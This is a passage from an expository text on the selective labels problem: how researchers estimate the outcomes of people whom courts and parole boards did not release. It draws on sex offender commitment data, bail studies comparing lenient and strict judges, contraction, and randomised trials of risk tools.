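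### People assessed as sexual predators and released anyway

Washington State passed the first "sexually violent predator" law in 1990. These laws let the state keep a sex offender in a locked institution after his prison sentence ends if he has a mental abnormality or personality disorder that makes him likely to commit more sexual violence. Twenty states and the federal government had such laws by 2018. Specialists assess each person and write down a prediction before the case goes to court, but some of the people they judge dangerous go free anyway because a prosecutor declines the case, a jury disagrees or the two sides settle.

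Legislators had assumed the danger was very high. A member of the Kansas legislature testified in 1994 that such people would reoffend 50 to 90 per cent of the time. In *Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators*, Lave and Zimring (2018) searched the records of the Kansas law and found no study that supported the claim.

They then described an unfinished study from California. Until 2006 California was the only state that limited each commitment to two years. To keep someone longer, the state needed two professionals to find him dangerous again and a jury to agree beyond reasonable doubt, and some people got out at each renewal. Jesus Padilla, a psychologist at Atascadero State Hospital, identified 121 people who had left without significant treatment and found good records for 93 of them. Over an average of 4.7 years after release, not counting time back in custody, police arrested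 six of the 93 (6.5 per cent) for a sexual offence involving contact and 28 for something else.

The Static-99, the standard risk tool for these cases, scores sex offenders on factors such as age and earlier offences. Padilla's group had an average score of six, for which the tool's published tables gave a 36 per cent chance of a new conviction within five years. At that rate, about 33 of the 93 people with good records would have been convicted, but police arrested six. Even if all 28 people without good records had committed a new sexual offence, the total would be 34 out of 121, or 28 per cent, which is still below the predicted rate.

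These figures are now hard to check. After Padilla testified about them in court, California's Department of Mental Health stopped the study and destroyed the paper files. An inquiry cleared him of obtaining criminal records improperly, but he never got permission to continue, and he died in 2013. Lave and Zimring eventually obtained some data files from the state, but they were too damaged to use. The 6.5 per cent figure therefore rests on Padilla's testimony and memoranda, as reported by Lave and Zimring, who oppose these laws. Arrests also miss offences that victims never report, which is a serious problem with sexual crime.

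The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Six-Year Follow-Up of 135 Released Sex Offenders Recommended for Commitment* (2007) covers people referred for commitment in the 1990s for whom prosecutors filed no petition. Within six years, courts had convicted 31 of the 135 (23 per cent) of a new sexual felony and another 14 of some other violent felony, together a third of the group. Half had a new felony conviction of some kind. By the end of the follow-up, eight had been referred again and committed, and six were serving life without parole.

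These rates may be too low because they are based on convictions, which are rarer than arrests, and because the six years included any time a person spent back in prison. Prosecutors also chose which cases to drop. If they pursued the most dangerous people, those they committed would have reoffended at higher rates than the 135 had they been released. Most of the 135 were not later convicted of a sexual felony, but a court that judged them harmless in 1999 would have been badly wrong.

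| State | People followed | Average or fixed follow-up | What counted as failure | Share who failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 93 | 4.7 years at liberty | Arrest for a contact sexual offence | 6.5% |
| Minnesota | 161 | 4 years | New conviction for a sexual offence | 6.5% |
| New Jersey | 102 | 6.5 years | New conviction for a sexual offence | 10.5% |
| Washington | 135 | 6 years | New conviction for a sexual felony | 23% |

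Lave and Zimring explain the gap between California and Washington by age. The Washington group averaged 38 years old, and Padilla testified that the California group averaged about 50. In Washington, the rate of new sexual felonies was 39 per cent among people released before age 30 and zero among those released at 50 or over. (Their article sometimes gives Washington's overall rate as 33 per cent, which is the figure for all violent felonies.) They conclude that the two sets of results are perfectly consistent.

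Age probably explains much of it, but not all. Only 16 people in the Washington group were 50 or older, so even if the true rate at that age were 10 per cent, there would be a nearly one in five chance that none of them had a new conviction. The rate also didn't fall steadily with age. It was 18 per cent for people in their thirties and 29 per cent for those in their forties. If half of Padilla's group were in their forties and half were older, the Washington rates would predict about 14 sexual offenders among the 93, more than twice the number he found.

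The rate also depends on how many people a state refers for possible commitment. Duwe (2014), in *To What Extent Does Civil Commitment Reduce Sexual Recidivism?*, reports that Minnesota's prison department referred about 26 people a year until late 2003. It began referring about six times as many after a public outcry over the murder of a student, Dru Sjodin. The average person referred was probably less dangerous after the increase, so Minnesota's 6.5 per cent may partly reflect the larger number of referrals. Conditions of release can also lower the rate. Montaldi (2015), in *A Study of the Efficacy of the Sexually Violent Predator Act*, assembled records on 710 people in Florida whom specialists had recommended for commitment and who later went free. Courts had released some of them under settlement agreements that imposed conditions, and these people might have behaved differently without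 those conditions.

In New York, researchers matched people who came close to civil commitment under the state's new law with similar offenders who had left prison before the law existed. The earlier offenders were released because their sentences had ended, regardless of their perceived risk. Within five years, police had rearrested 11.6 per cent of them for a sexual offence. The two groups could still differ in ways the researchers did not observe.

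The figure is lower for ordinary sex offenders. The US Department of Justice followed 20,422 people released from prison in 30 states in 2005 after sentences for rape or sexual assault, and police rearrested 5.6 per cent of them for such a crime within five years. Washington's specialists picked out a far more dangerous group than this, but the group California's specialists picked out was, on Padilla's numbers, about as dangerous as ordinary sex offenders.

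### Prisoners sentenced to death or to life

Courts have also changed the sentences of people convicted of the most serious crimes. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, and about 600 prisoners on death row received other sentences, usually life. The criminologists James Marquart and Jonathan Sorensen traced 558 of them. By the late 1980s, about 240 had left prison and had spent an average of about five years outside. One of those released had killed again.

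The ruling spared these prisoners from execution, but parole boards decided whom to release, and more than half had not been released. The low figure therefore describes the people the boards thought safest. It also came too early to include Kenneth McDuff, who had been on death row in Texas for murder. Texas paroled him in 1989, and juries later convicted him of two murders he committed after his release. Because the count is only one, a single further case would raise the rate a lot, though even several more would leave it far below what the original death sentences might lead people to expect.

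Boards and judges had less say over releases in Maryland. In *Unger v. State* (2012), the state's highest court opened the way to new trials for prisoners convicted decades earlier, because judges had told their jurors that they could decide the law for themselves. Prosecutors could not easily retry cases from the 1960s and 1970s, so they agreed to release most of the prisoners for time served. Nearly 200 went free, most of them convicted of murder. They were in their sixties on average and had spent about 40 years in prison. The Justice Policy Institute, which campaigns for shorter sentences, reported in 2018 that fewer than 3 per cent had returned.

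A similar release followed two Supreme Court decisions, *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) and *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016), which ended mandatory life without parole for crimes committed before the age of 18 and applied that rule to old cases. Philadelphia had more prisoners serving these sentences than any other city. Researchers at Montclair State University counted 174 who had been released by 2020. Police had rearrested six, and courts had convicted two, one of contempt and one of robbery. The average time since release was only 21 months, and a judge and the parole board had reviewed each case before release.

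Both groups were middle-aged or older when they left prison, and crime falls steeply with age whether or not a person has been locked up. Maryland's experience is good evidence that the state could have released these men at 60 without much danger, but it doesn't show whether the state could have safely released them at 35, because no court ordered their release then.

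## Comparing lenient and strict judges

Court orders that free hundreds of people at once are rare, but any court with several judges produces similar evidence on a smaller scale every working day. New York City rotates its bail judges through shifts in five county courthouses (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull 2020, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*). A person arrested on Monday may go before a judge who releases 90% of defendants, while someone with a similar record arrested on Tuesday goes before one who releases 70%. If the two judges see similar people, the lenient judge's records include outcomes for the kind of defendant the strict judge would have held.

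Dershowitz had no evidence that his two judges saw similar defendants. Economists now look for courts that assign cases to judges by rota. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for such studies, gives two conditions. Courts must assign cases to judges at random, and the choice of judge must affect the outcome only through the decision to release or detain.

Researchers can only partly check the first condition, by comparing the charges and criminal records of defendants who came before lenient and strict judges. In New York, these hardly differ within the same courthouse and period. Unrecorded facts could still differ, though this seems unlikely when a rota assigns the judges. The second condition is easier to break. Some defendants go home on a promise to return, while others post bail money that they lose if they skip court. Two judges who release the same share of people on different terms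 could therefore have different failure rates.

For each defendant, researchers measure the judge's leniency by the release rate in the judge's other cases. Including the defendant's own case would let facts about that defendant affect a measure that is supposed to be independent of them. *Leniency Designs* recommends an estimator that removes the remaining bias when a study has many judges.

### Contraction

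*The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and her co-authors, presents a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 11 fail. A researcher wants to know whether an algorithm would choose better than the strict judge.

The researcher starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and has the algorithm rank them by risk, using only the facts in their files. The researcher then removes the 20 with the highest scores, as if a court had detained them, which leaves 70 people, the same number the strict judge released. Finally, the researcher counts the failures among those 70. If there are nine, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

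| Who chose the 70 or 90 people released | Released | Failures | Failure rate among released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Strict judge | 70 | 11 | 15.7% |
| Lenient judge, after removing 20 people at random | 70 | 14 on average | 20% |
| Lenient judge, after removing the algorithm's 20 | 70 | 9 | 12.9% |

Removing people at random would leave 14 failures on average, so the strict judge has some skill, and the algorithm has more. All 90 people were released and the court recorded what they did, so nobody had to guess an outcome. Unobservables therefore distort this comparison less than most. The algorithm may have no information about a defendant's manner in court, but its evaluation depends on what the defendant actually did.

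The numbers in the example are far too small to show whether the algorithm or the strict judge is better. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of two or more failures about 70% of the time. A real study needs thousands of cases at each level of leniency.

Contraction provides no evidence about the ten people the lenient judge held. They stay in jail, so the nine failures result from both the judge's decisions and the algorithm's. Suppose the algorithm, ranking all 100 people by itself, would have released four of those ten. Nobody knows how the four would have behaved. If the judge held them for threatening a witness in the corridor, the algorithm's result benefits from information that was not in its data. Contraction can test release rates only up to 90 per cent, the rate of the most lenient judge.

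### The New York bail study

The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). It concluded that an algorithm could cut missed court dates, which the paper calls crime, by up to 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more missed court dates. The main model predicts only missed court dates because New York law required bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court.

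A 2017 working paper by Kleinberg and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and had a bail hearing. Judges released 73.6 per cent of them, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed a court date. The researchers fitted the model to 443,751 cases, tested it on another 110,938, and kept the rest for a final check. The model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. It used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race.

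For the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, the model predicted a 62.6 per cent chance of missing a court date. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3 per cent of those released did miss court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and released these defendants anyway because they hate to jail people before trial. The researchers used differences in leniency between judges to separate the two explanations.

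The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had ranked defendants by risk as the model does and only detained people at a lower level of risk, its extra detentions would all have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants. Only a third of them did. The others came from across the whole range of risk, which suggests that the judges were ranking people badly.

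Contraction then measured the size of the mistake. The second group's extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of extra people to detain from those the most lenient judges released, in order of predicted risk, the reduction would have been 20.1 per cent. It could have matched the judges' 9.9 per cent by raising the detention rate by only 2.8 percentage points. Averaged over all four stricter groups, the algorithm needed about half as many extra detentions as the judges to get the same result.

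The lenient judges might have been unusually good at spotting dangers not recorded in the files, in which case the algorithm's results would partly reflect their skill. To test this, the researchers fitted a model only to people released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict failures among people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had weeded out hidden risks, the stricter judges' defendants would have failed more often than the model predicted, but they failed about as often as predicted.

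### How much depends on assumptions

Contraction alone cannot establish the headline gains. They come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranks all defendants afresh, so it jails some people whom judges released and releases some whom judges jailed. The second group has no observed outcomes, so the simulation fills them in from released defendants with similar files, which again assumes that outcomes are missing at random.

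They then made the harshest assumption. At each level of predicted risk, they accepted the filled-in outcomes only for as large a share of people as the most lenient judges had released, and assumed that everyone else would fail. In the small example, all ten held people would count as failures. The reduction in missed court dates fell to about 14 per cent, which is 58.3 per cent of its earlier size. The reduction in detention fell to about 19 per cent, which is 44.2 per cent of its earlier size.

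Much of the gain remains under the harsh version because most of it comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are recorded. The evidence is weaker for releasing people now in jail, which is what reformers care about most. Even the harsh version is not a true worst case, because it still assumes that people whom strict judges held and lenient judges would have released fail at the predicted rate. The similar caseloads and the check on the lenient judges' skill support that assumption.

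Judges may also know things that the model does not. If that knowledge helped them, they should do better than a model that predicts judges' decisions from the files. Kleinberg and colleagues built such a model, and it beat the real judges. If it had matched the second group's extra detentions, this model would have cut missed court dates by 13.4 per cent, compared with the judges' 9.9 per cent. On average, then, what the judges picked up in the courtroom made their decisions worse. They may still be right in some cases, for example about a threat, even if they are usually misled by things like a defendant's clothes.

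Judges may have been trying to prevent something other than missed court dates, but ranking defendants by the risk of a missed date would also have reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 per cent. Training the model on those crimes instead increased the reduction to 57.3 per cent. All of these gains are calculated as if judges followed the algorithm in every case. The gains were smaller but still large in records of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 urban counties. Those records do not identify the judges, so the researchers could not use leniency as a check.

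Other researchers have used differences between judges to test a much cruder tool. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) estimates, separately for each judge, how many people would miss court if judges followed a simple rule for release. The estimates were all about 12 to 14 per cent. They included estimates for some judges who already agreed with the rule in nearly 80 per cent of cases, which depend mostly on recorded outcomes.

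Later researchers are more cautious about replacing bail judges. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. However, he found that the effects of replacing judges altogether were ambiguous. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who overrode an algorithm's advice. Nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better.

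### A judge who releases everyone

Contraction starts with the most lenient judge and works towards lower release rates. Arnold and colleagues go the other way, estimating what would happen before an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everybody and so has almost no missing outcomes. New York has no such judge, so they extrapolate the pattern across real judges to a release rate of 100 per cent.

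In the example, 15.7 per cent of the people the strict judge released failed, compared with 20 per cent of those the lenient judge released. A straight line through these two points reaches 22.1 per cent at full release. About 22 of the 100 defendants would therefore fail if all were released, which is the lenient judge's 18 plus about four of the ten people that judge held.

Arnold and colleagues used 595,186 cases and 268 judges to estimate the failure rate if every defendant were released, counting either a missed court date or a new arrest as failure. They fitted a straight line, a curve and a more flexible local line, separately for white and Black defendants. The local line gave an estimate of 34.6 per cent for white defendants and 43.6 per cent for Black defendants, each with a standard error of 1.6 points. The other two fits gave broadly similar results.

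This provides an estimate for the whole population, including the people whom judges held, so researchers can check an algorithm against everyone rather than only the released. The researchers built a model like Kleinberg and colleagues' and set it to release 73 per cent of defendants. They estimated that 22.6 per cent of all white defendants would be released and then fail, compared with 21.3 per cent of all Black defendants. Dividing these figures by each group's overall failure rate shows that the model would release about 65 per cent of the white defendants who would fail, but only 49 per cent of the Black defendants who would fail.

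The algorithm released white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants who would behave the same way, averaged over those who would fail and those who would not. Using only released defendants gave a gap 1.2 points smaller, so the missing outcomes had little effect on this estimate. Kleinberg and colleagues had found that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates while leaving the racial make-up of the jail almost unchanged. Both findings can be true, since the make-up of a jail does not show whether an algorithm treats equally risky people alike.

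The method does not require judges to agree on who is riskier, an assumption made in many studies of lenient judges. That assumption can easily be wrong. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example with three judges who each decide 1,000 cases involving 600 negligent and 400 careful people. The judge who finds the most people liable, 590, wrongly blames only 20 careful people. The one who finds the fewest liable, 510, wrongly blames 180. The strictest judge is also the most accurate, so the judges are not ranking people in the same order and differing only in how many they find liable.

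Differences in skill between judges can still distort the extrapolation. Suppose the lenient judge in the bail example chooses whom to release no better than at random, while the strict judge has real skill. The 20 per cent failure rate among the lenient judge's 90 releases would then hold for all 100 defendants, so two of the ten people held would fail if released, rather than the four extrapolated. The line would be too steep because it joins a skilled judge's result to an unskilled judge's. Using many judges helps only if skill does not rise or fall with leniency.

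The line could also be too shallow, if the lenient judge held ten people because they were plainly dangerous. Without an assumption about the line's shape, the lenient judge's files show only that between 18 and 28 of the 100 would fail. Any more precise estimate depends on the researchers' choice of line or curve.

The extrapolation is even less informative about a small group that is never released. If one defendant in 100 faces a charge on which no judge grants release, the overall failure rate is only one percentage point higher if all of them would fail than if none would. That difference is smaller than the standard error of 1.6 points, so the extrapolation could be accurate for the whole city without showing how often these defendants would fail.

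### Pooling decision-makers

A judge who is strict overall may be lenient with some kinds of people. Suppose that of 100 defendants, 50 are charged with drug offences and 50 with assault. One judge releases 45 of the drug defendants and 25 of the assault defendants, and a second judge releases 25 of the drug defendants and 45 of the assault defendants. Each judge holds 30 people whose outcomes are unknown, so either judge's files alone leave a 30-point range for the overall failure rate. A researcher who uses the first judge's files for drug cases and the second's for assaults has only five unknown outcomes in each group, which narrows the range to 10 points.

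Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when pooling gives an exact answer and when it gives only bounds. Their exact formula, applied to two judges and defendants whose files look the same, is a ratio:

failure rate for everyone = (difference in failures per 100 cases) ÷ (difference in releases per 100 cases)

In the contraction example, the lenient judge had 20 more releases and seven more failures than the strict one, so the formula gives an overall failure rate of 35 per cent. The true rate cannot exceed 28 per cent, because 18 of the 90 people the lenient judge released failed, and even if all ten others would have failed, the total would be 28 out of 100.

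The formula gives the wrong answer because it treats the 20 extra people as typical of all 100, when they are borderline cases and most of the 70 whom both judges would release are safer. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only if a person's unrecorded risk is unrelated to how much the choice of judge affects that person's chance of release. They consider this assumption too strong for most uses. Bail judges try to detain the riskier people, so in a courtroom the assumption would be true only by coincidence.

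Where it fails, they calculate the narrowest bounds that the combined records support. Each judge's records give a range for the true rate, and because the judges see similar people, the true rate must lie within all the ranges. They then train a prediction model to perform as well as possible across the values the bounds allow. The model did better than existing methods in their tests, but they could check its predictions only where they had the full outcomes.

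The same idea works outside bail courts. Chen and colleagues describe a study of immigration detention by Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi (2022), who relied on the near-random assignment of detainees to prisons with different release rates. The comparison depends on chance sending similar people to officials who decide differently.

### Parole boards

Unlike bail judges, parole boards decide whether to release people already convicted, usually of serious crimes. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (2024), Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus used data on people the New York State Parole Board released between 2012 and 2015 to build models that predict arrests within three years of release. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the overall arrest rate or the arrest rate for violent felonies.

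This result depends on people whom the board refused, so it relies more on assumptions than the contraction results from New York's bail courts do. Contraction can show that a board should have refused some of the people it released, but it can confirm a doubling of the release rate only if some panels already release people at twice the average rate. Otherwise, the estimate for refused prisoners relies on the outcomes of released prisoners with similar files. Commissioners interview each applicant and may have heard something that isn't in the files. However, the bail study found that such impressions made judges' decisions worse.

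In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism*, the statistician Richard Berk (2017) studied the effect of giving forecasts to Pennsylvania's parole board. The board released about as many people as before, but the mix of people changed, and Berk found that re-arrests probably fell. This is good evidence that the forecasts helped the board choose among people it might release. The study has no outcomes for prisoners the board would have kept in prison with or without a forecast.

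Comparing lenient and strict commissioners is harder than comparing judges because New York's commissioners sit in panels of two or three. Suppose three members decide by majority and rank prisoners in the same order of risk. The panel releases the same share of prisoners as the member with the middle release rate would. If one commissioner would release 60 of 100 prisoners and the other two would each release 20, the panel releases 20. The lenient commissioner's votes may be on record, but the 40 other prisoners that commissioner would have released stay in prison, so nobody learns how they would have behaved.

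These outcomes require at least two lenient members on the same panel. If a board of 12 has two such members and draws its panels of three at random, both will sit on about one panel in 22. Twelve people can form 220 panels of three, so even 10,000 hearings would give each panel only about 45 cases, too few to measure its leniency well. If the board sends particular commissioners to particular prisons, the panels also see different kinds of prisoner, and the comparison no longer has the random assignment it depends on.

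Comparing officials can reveal outcomes only for people whom some officials would release and others would jail. In the two-judge court, the lenient judge's files cover the 20 extra people in every 100 whom that judge released, but not the ten who stayed in jail. A third judge who released 95 would still leave five without recorded outcomes. If no judge in the court ever releases people charged with murder, the records will contain no outcomes for released murder defendants, whichever judge handles their cases.

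## Randomised trials and release in order to learn

When a court never releases some kinds of defendants, officials can learn what those defendants would do by releasing some of them and recording what happens. Researchers have run similar trials since the 1960s, but they usually randomised something milder than release itself, such as the advice a judge received or the month in which a prisoner went home.

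### The Manhattan Bail Project

In 1960 Louis Schweitzer, a chemical engineer turned philanthropist, learned from a New York jail official that thousands of people were awaiting trial in the city's jails because they could not pay a bail bondsman. According to the *Status Report* (1991) of the Vera Institute of Justice, which grew out of his response, judges could release people on recognisance, meaning on a promise to return, but did so in less than 1 per cent of cases. Schweitzer's staff thought that many of those in jail would return to court because they had jobs, homes and families. Court records offered little evidence on whether this was true, because judges had released so few people this way.

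The staff interviewed defendants and scored them on a point system that covered these ties. They then randomly split the defendants with enough points into two groups and recommended release to the judge for only one. Charles Ares, Anne Rankin and Herbert Sturz reported the first year's results in 1963. Judges released 59 per cent of the recommended defendants on recognisance and 16 per cent of the other group. Over about three years, some 3,500 people went free on the project's recommendation, and fewer than 2 per cent deliberately stayed away from court.

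For every 100 eligible defendants, the recommendation led to about 43 additional releases, and nearly all of those people returned to court. The project did not test release for anyone its staff had screened out. It excluded people charged with homicide or with certain sexual and drug offences, and made no recommendation for anyone with too few points. It also measured missed court dates, which are weak evidence about new crimes.

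Release on recognisance spread quickly. In early 1967, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Bail and parole jumping*, 72.5 per cent of Manhattan defendants were released before their cases ended, about half of them (more than a third of all defendants) on recognisance.

A later Vera experiment was less informative. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Bronx Sentencing Project* (1973) compared defendants referred to a supervision programme with a control group. The referred group received fewer prison sentences, though the difference was not statistically significant, and did not reoffend more. If the referrals kept few extra people out of prison, the reoffending figures are weak evidence of how people who would otherwise have been imprisoned behave.

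### Six months early in California

In the 1960s California's prison department ran several studies of whether longer prison terms change what people do afterwards, comparing men who had served long terms with similar men who had served short ones. The men with longer terms generally did worse or no differently. The gap shrank as the researchers matched the two groups more closely, which suggests that much of it came from the board's choice of whom to keep longer. *Time Served in Prison and Parole Outcome* (Berecochea, Jaman and Jones, 1973) reported a trial designed to remove that choice.

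Between March and August 1970 the parole board set release dates for 4,866 men. The researchers wanted to bring some dates forward by six months, so they left out the 2,584 men who were due out within six months. Of the other 2,282, the board removed 972. Its grounds included first-degree murder, an expected need for more observation, and a "special case" label for public officials, major drug dealers and men it thought especially violent or likely to attract publicity. It could also remove men for any other reason it thought appropriate. By an oversight, nobody recorded which men it had removed or why.

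The researchers used a table of random numbers to divide the remaining 1,310 men into two groups. After some were dropped from the study, 564 men left prison early, having served 31.3 months on average, and 574 left on their original dates, after 37.9 months. Berecochea and Jaman (1981) report in *Time Served in Prison and Parole Outcome* that after two years, 26.8 per cent of the men released early had gone back to prison, compared with 22.6 per cent of the others.

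Berecochea and Jaman found that this gap was not statistically significant and concluded that the true difference was zero. Their data don't support so firm a conclusion, because the gap is 4.3 points, give or take about five. Early release could have made no difference or raised the rate of return by nine points. They also reported that 52.6 per cent of the early group had a "favorable" outcome, against 60.5 per cent of the others. They didn't test this second gap because they had not planned the comparison in advance, but it would have been significant under the usual test for a planned comparison.

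The trial may overstate the harm. The researchers dropped 99 men from the control group and 73 from the early group because they had died, escaped, lost their parole date or left the study for other reasons. Men in the control group had six more months to escape or lose a parole date through misconduct. If some did, the control group lost some of its highest-risk men before follow-up began.

If the whole gap is real, releasing 564 men early led to about 24 additional returns to prison within two years and roughly 280 fewer years of imprisonment. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the men did to be sent back. The board ordered about half of the returns in each group without a new court sentence.

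The trial has a more basic limit for the selective labels problem, because the board had already decided to release every man in it. It shows what happens if such men leave six months sooner, but nothing about men whom the board refused to release. Berecochea and colleagues acknowledged the drawbacks of using random assignment. The difference in time served was small, only about half of the men who could have taken part did so, those who took part differed from those who didn't, and prisoners and staff heard about the study.

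### Randomising the advice

Judges may accept a trial in which they still decide every case, whereas jailing people at random would be unthinkable. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge either releases the arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

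The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The interim analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. A false positive here is a person who gets cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Some people pay cash bail and go home, but the court still doesn't learn what they would have done without the deposit.

Apart from sampling error, the trial can measure exactly how much the score changes the number of mistakes the judge makes, but it can't measure the number itself, with or without the score. Suppose the imaginary court runs such a trial with 2,000 defendants, 1,000 in each half. Without the score, its judges release 600, of whom 120 fail and 480 don't. With the score, they release 650, of whom 126 fail and 524 don't.

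Nobody knows how many people in each half would not fail if released, but the number should be about the same in both because the halves were drawn at random. If it is 800, judges without the score make 320 false positives (800 minus 480) and judges with it make 276 (800 minus 524). If it is 600, they make 120 and 76. The difference is 44 whatever the number is. Judges with the score therefore make 44 fewer false positives and six more false negatives, or 38 fewer errors per 1,000 cases.

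Adding up errors in this way treats both kinds as equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues let the reader choose a number l, which is the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. In his commentary on the trial, D'Amour shows that the change in total cost then depends only on two things that courts already record:

change in cost = (1 + l) × (change in share released who then fail) − l × (change in share released)

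With l = 1, the example gives 2 × 0.006 − 0.05 = −0.038, which is the same 38 fewer errors per 1,000. If a needless detention matters only a tenth as much as a failure, l is 0.1 and the result is +0.0016, so the score makes outcomes slightly worse. The result is zero when l is about 0.14.

In Dane County the score made little difference. The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases without seeing it and 75.5 per cent after seeing it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes, and their estimates were fairly precise. Small effects seem to be common. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk tools in courts, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

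### An algorithm deciding alone

Nobody in Dane County let the tool decide a case. D'Amour explains that an analyst can work out what the tool would have recommended in any past case, but can't do the same for a human judge, because nobody can make the judge decide an old case again without the score.

As with the refused loans, the missing outcomes are those of people whom the judge held and the tool would have released. Suppose such a person would have failed. The tool would then have made a false negative, at a cost of 1, which the judge avoided. If the person would not have failed, the judge made a false positive, at a cost of l, which the tool would have avoided. Each such person can therefore move the comparison by 1 + l. If the trial has only one group of cases, the distance between the bounds is:

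width = (1 + l) × Pr(human detains, algorithm would release)

If l = 1 and disagreement of this kind occurs in 10 per cent of cases, the width is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Among 1,000 defendants, the tool might make up to 100 more errors than the judge on the 100 disputed cases, or up to 100 fewer. Without the score, the Dane County judge set cash bail against the tool's advice in 89 of 943 cases, or 9.4 per cent, which gives a width of about 0.19.

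A second group of cases narrows the bounds. Suppose the tool would release 70 of every 100 defendants. Judges without the score release 60 of those 70, and eight fail. Judges with the score also release 60 of the 70, but not the same kinds of people, and 12 fail. Either group alone leaves ten outcomes unknown. Because the groups are alike, their results can be combined. The cases decided without the score show that at least 52 of the 70 would not fail if released, and the cases decided with it show that at least 12 would. That leaves only six outcomes unknown, and the width of the bounds falls from 0.2 to 0.12. D'Amour notes that these bounds are tighter than those from the older approach of comparing the algorithm with the single most lenient decision-maker.

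Bounds this wide can still settle a question, and in Dane County some did. The tool was harsher than the judge. Without the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, so their outcomes are known. About 5 per cent of everyone in the trial had a new violent offence, or about 47 people in a group of 943. The best case for the tool is that all 47 were among the 195 and that none of the 89 people whom it would have released but the judge did not was dangerous. On the first assumption, the tool would have avoided 47 false negatives but added 148 false positives, for a net increase of 101 errors. On the second, it would have avoided another 89 errors, which still leaves it with about 12 more errors than the judge.

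That rough calculation agrees with the published finding that the tool alone would have made significantly more errors about violent crime than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues then found that the judge is better whenever l is at least 0.35 for violent crime and at least 1.63 for missed court dates. Below those values the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool was never shown to be better. Llama 3, an open-source language model given the same facts about each person, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge.

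These results don't contradict the New York bail study, in which an algorithm outperformed judges. That algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Dane County tool adds up a few facts by a fixed rule. The Dane County tool was also easy to assess because it was harsher than the judge, who had released the people it would have detained. A more lenient tool would have been much harder to assess.

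### Advice that nobody takes

Suppose the imaginary court's tool recommends releasing all 100 people in the never-released group, and the judges refuse every time, whether or not they see the score. Both halves of the trial then lack outcomes for these people. They make up 10 per cent of the 1,000 defendants, so with l = 1 the bounds are 0.2 apart, however long the trial runs.

The outcomes of the tool's release recommendations are visible only when a judge also agreed to release the person. Randomising advice produces new outcomes only to the extent that people follow the advice. This worked in Manhattan because judges acted on the recommendations, but researchers learned less in Dane County because the judge mostly decided as before.

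Statistical caution can make this worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues also worked out a rule under which a judge should follow the tool only where it would do better than the judge even if the missing outcomes were as bad for the tool as possible. That is sensible for a single decision. But where judges detain everyone, the worst case is always that every one of them would have failed, so the rule always keeps the judges' decision to detain and can never recommend the releases that would show whether the worst case is true.

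### Exploration

Machine learning researchers use the term "exploration" for making some choices in order to find out what happens. In a court, exploration means releasing some people whom judges would otherwise hold. In a classic version of the problem, called "apple tasting", a learner accepts or rejects items one at a time and finds out whether an item was good only if it accepts it, just as someone has to bite into a doubtful apple to learn whether it is rotten.

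*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), by Niki Kilbertus and co-authors, applies this to decisions about people. Decision-makers usually predict each person's risk and accept everyone below a cut-off, so the people above it never produce an outcome that could correct a bad prediction. The paper proposes learning the decision rule directly and having it accept people with some probability instead of giving a strict yes or no. In its experiments, this did better than learning to predict. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a thesis that includes this research, notes that earlier work had concluded that the best decisions should be partly random, even though that work assumed a person's recorded facts fully determined the outcome.

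A small random trial could have corrected the model of the lender that refused nine tenths of its applicants. The model put their chance of repaying at less than 1 per cent, but all of them would have repaid. If the lender had lent to 20 of them picked at random, all 20 would have repaid, and retraining on those loans would have raised the estimate.

Random choice also removes the problem of unobservables. If a lottery picks 20 of the 400 detained people, the choice can't depend on a threat made in the corridor or on a defendant's clothes.

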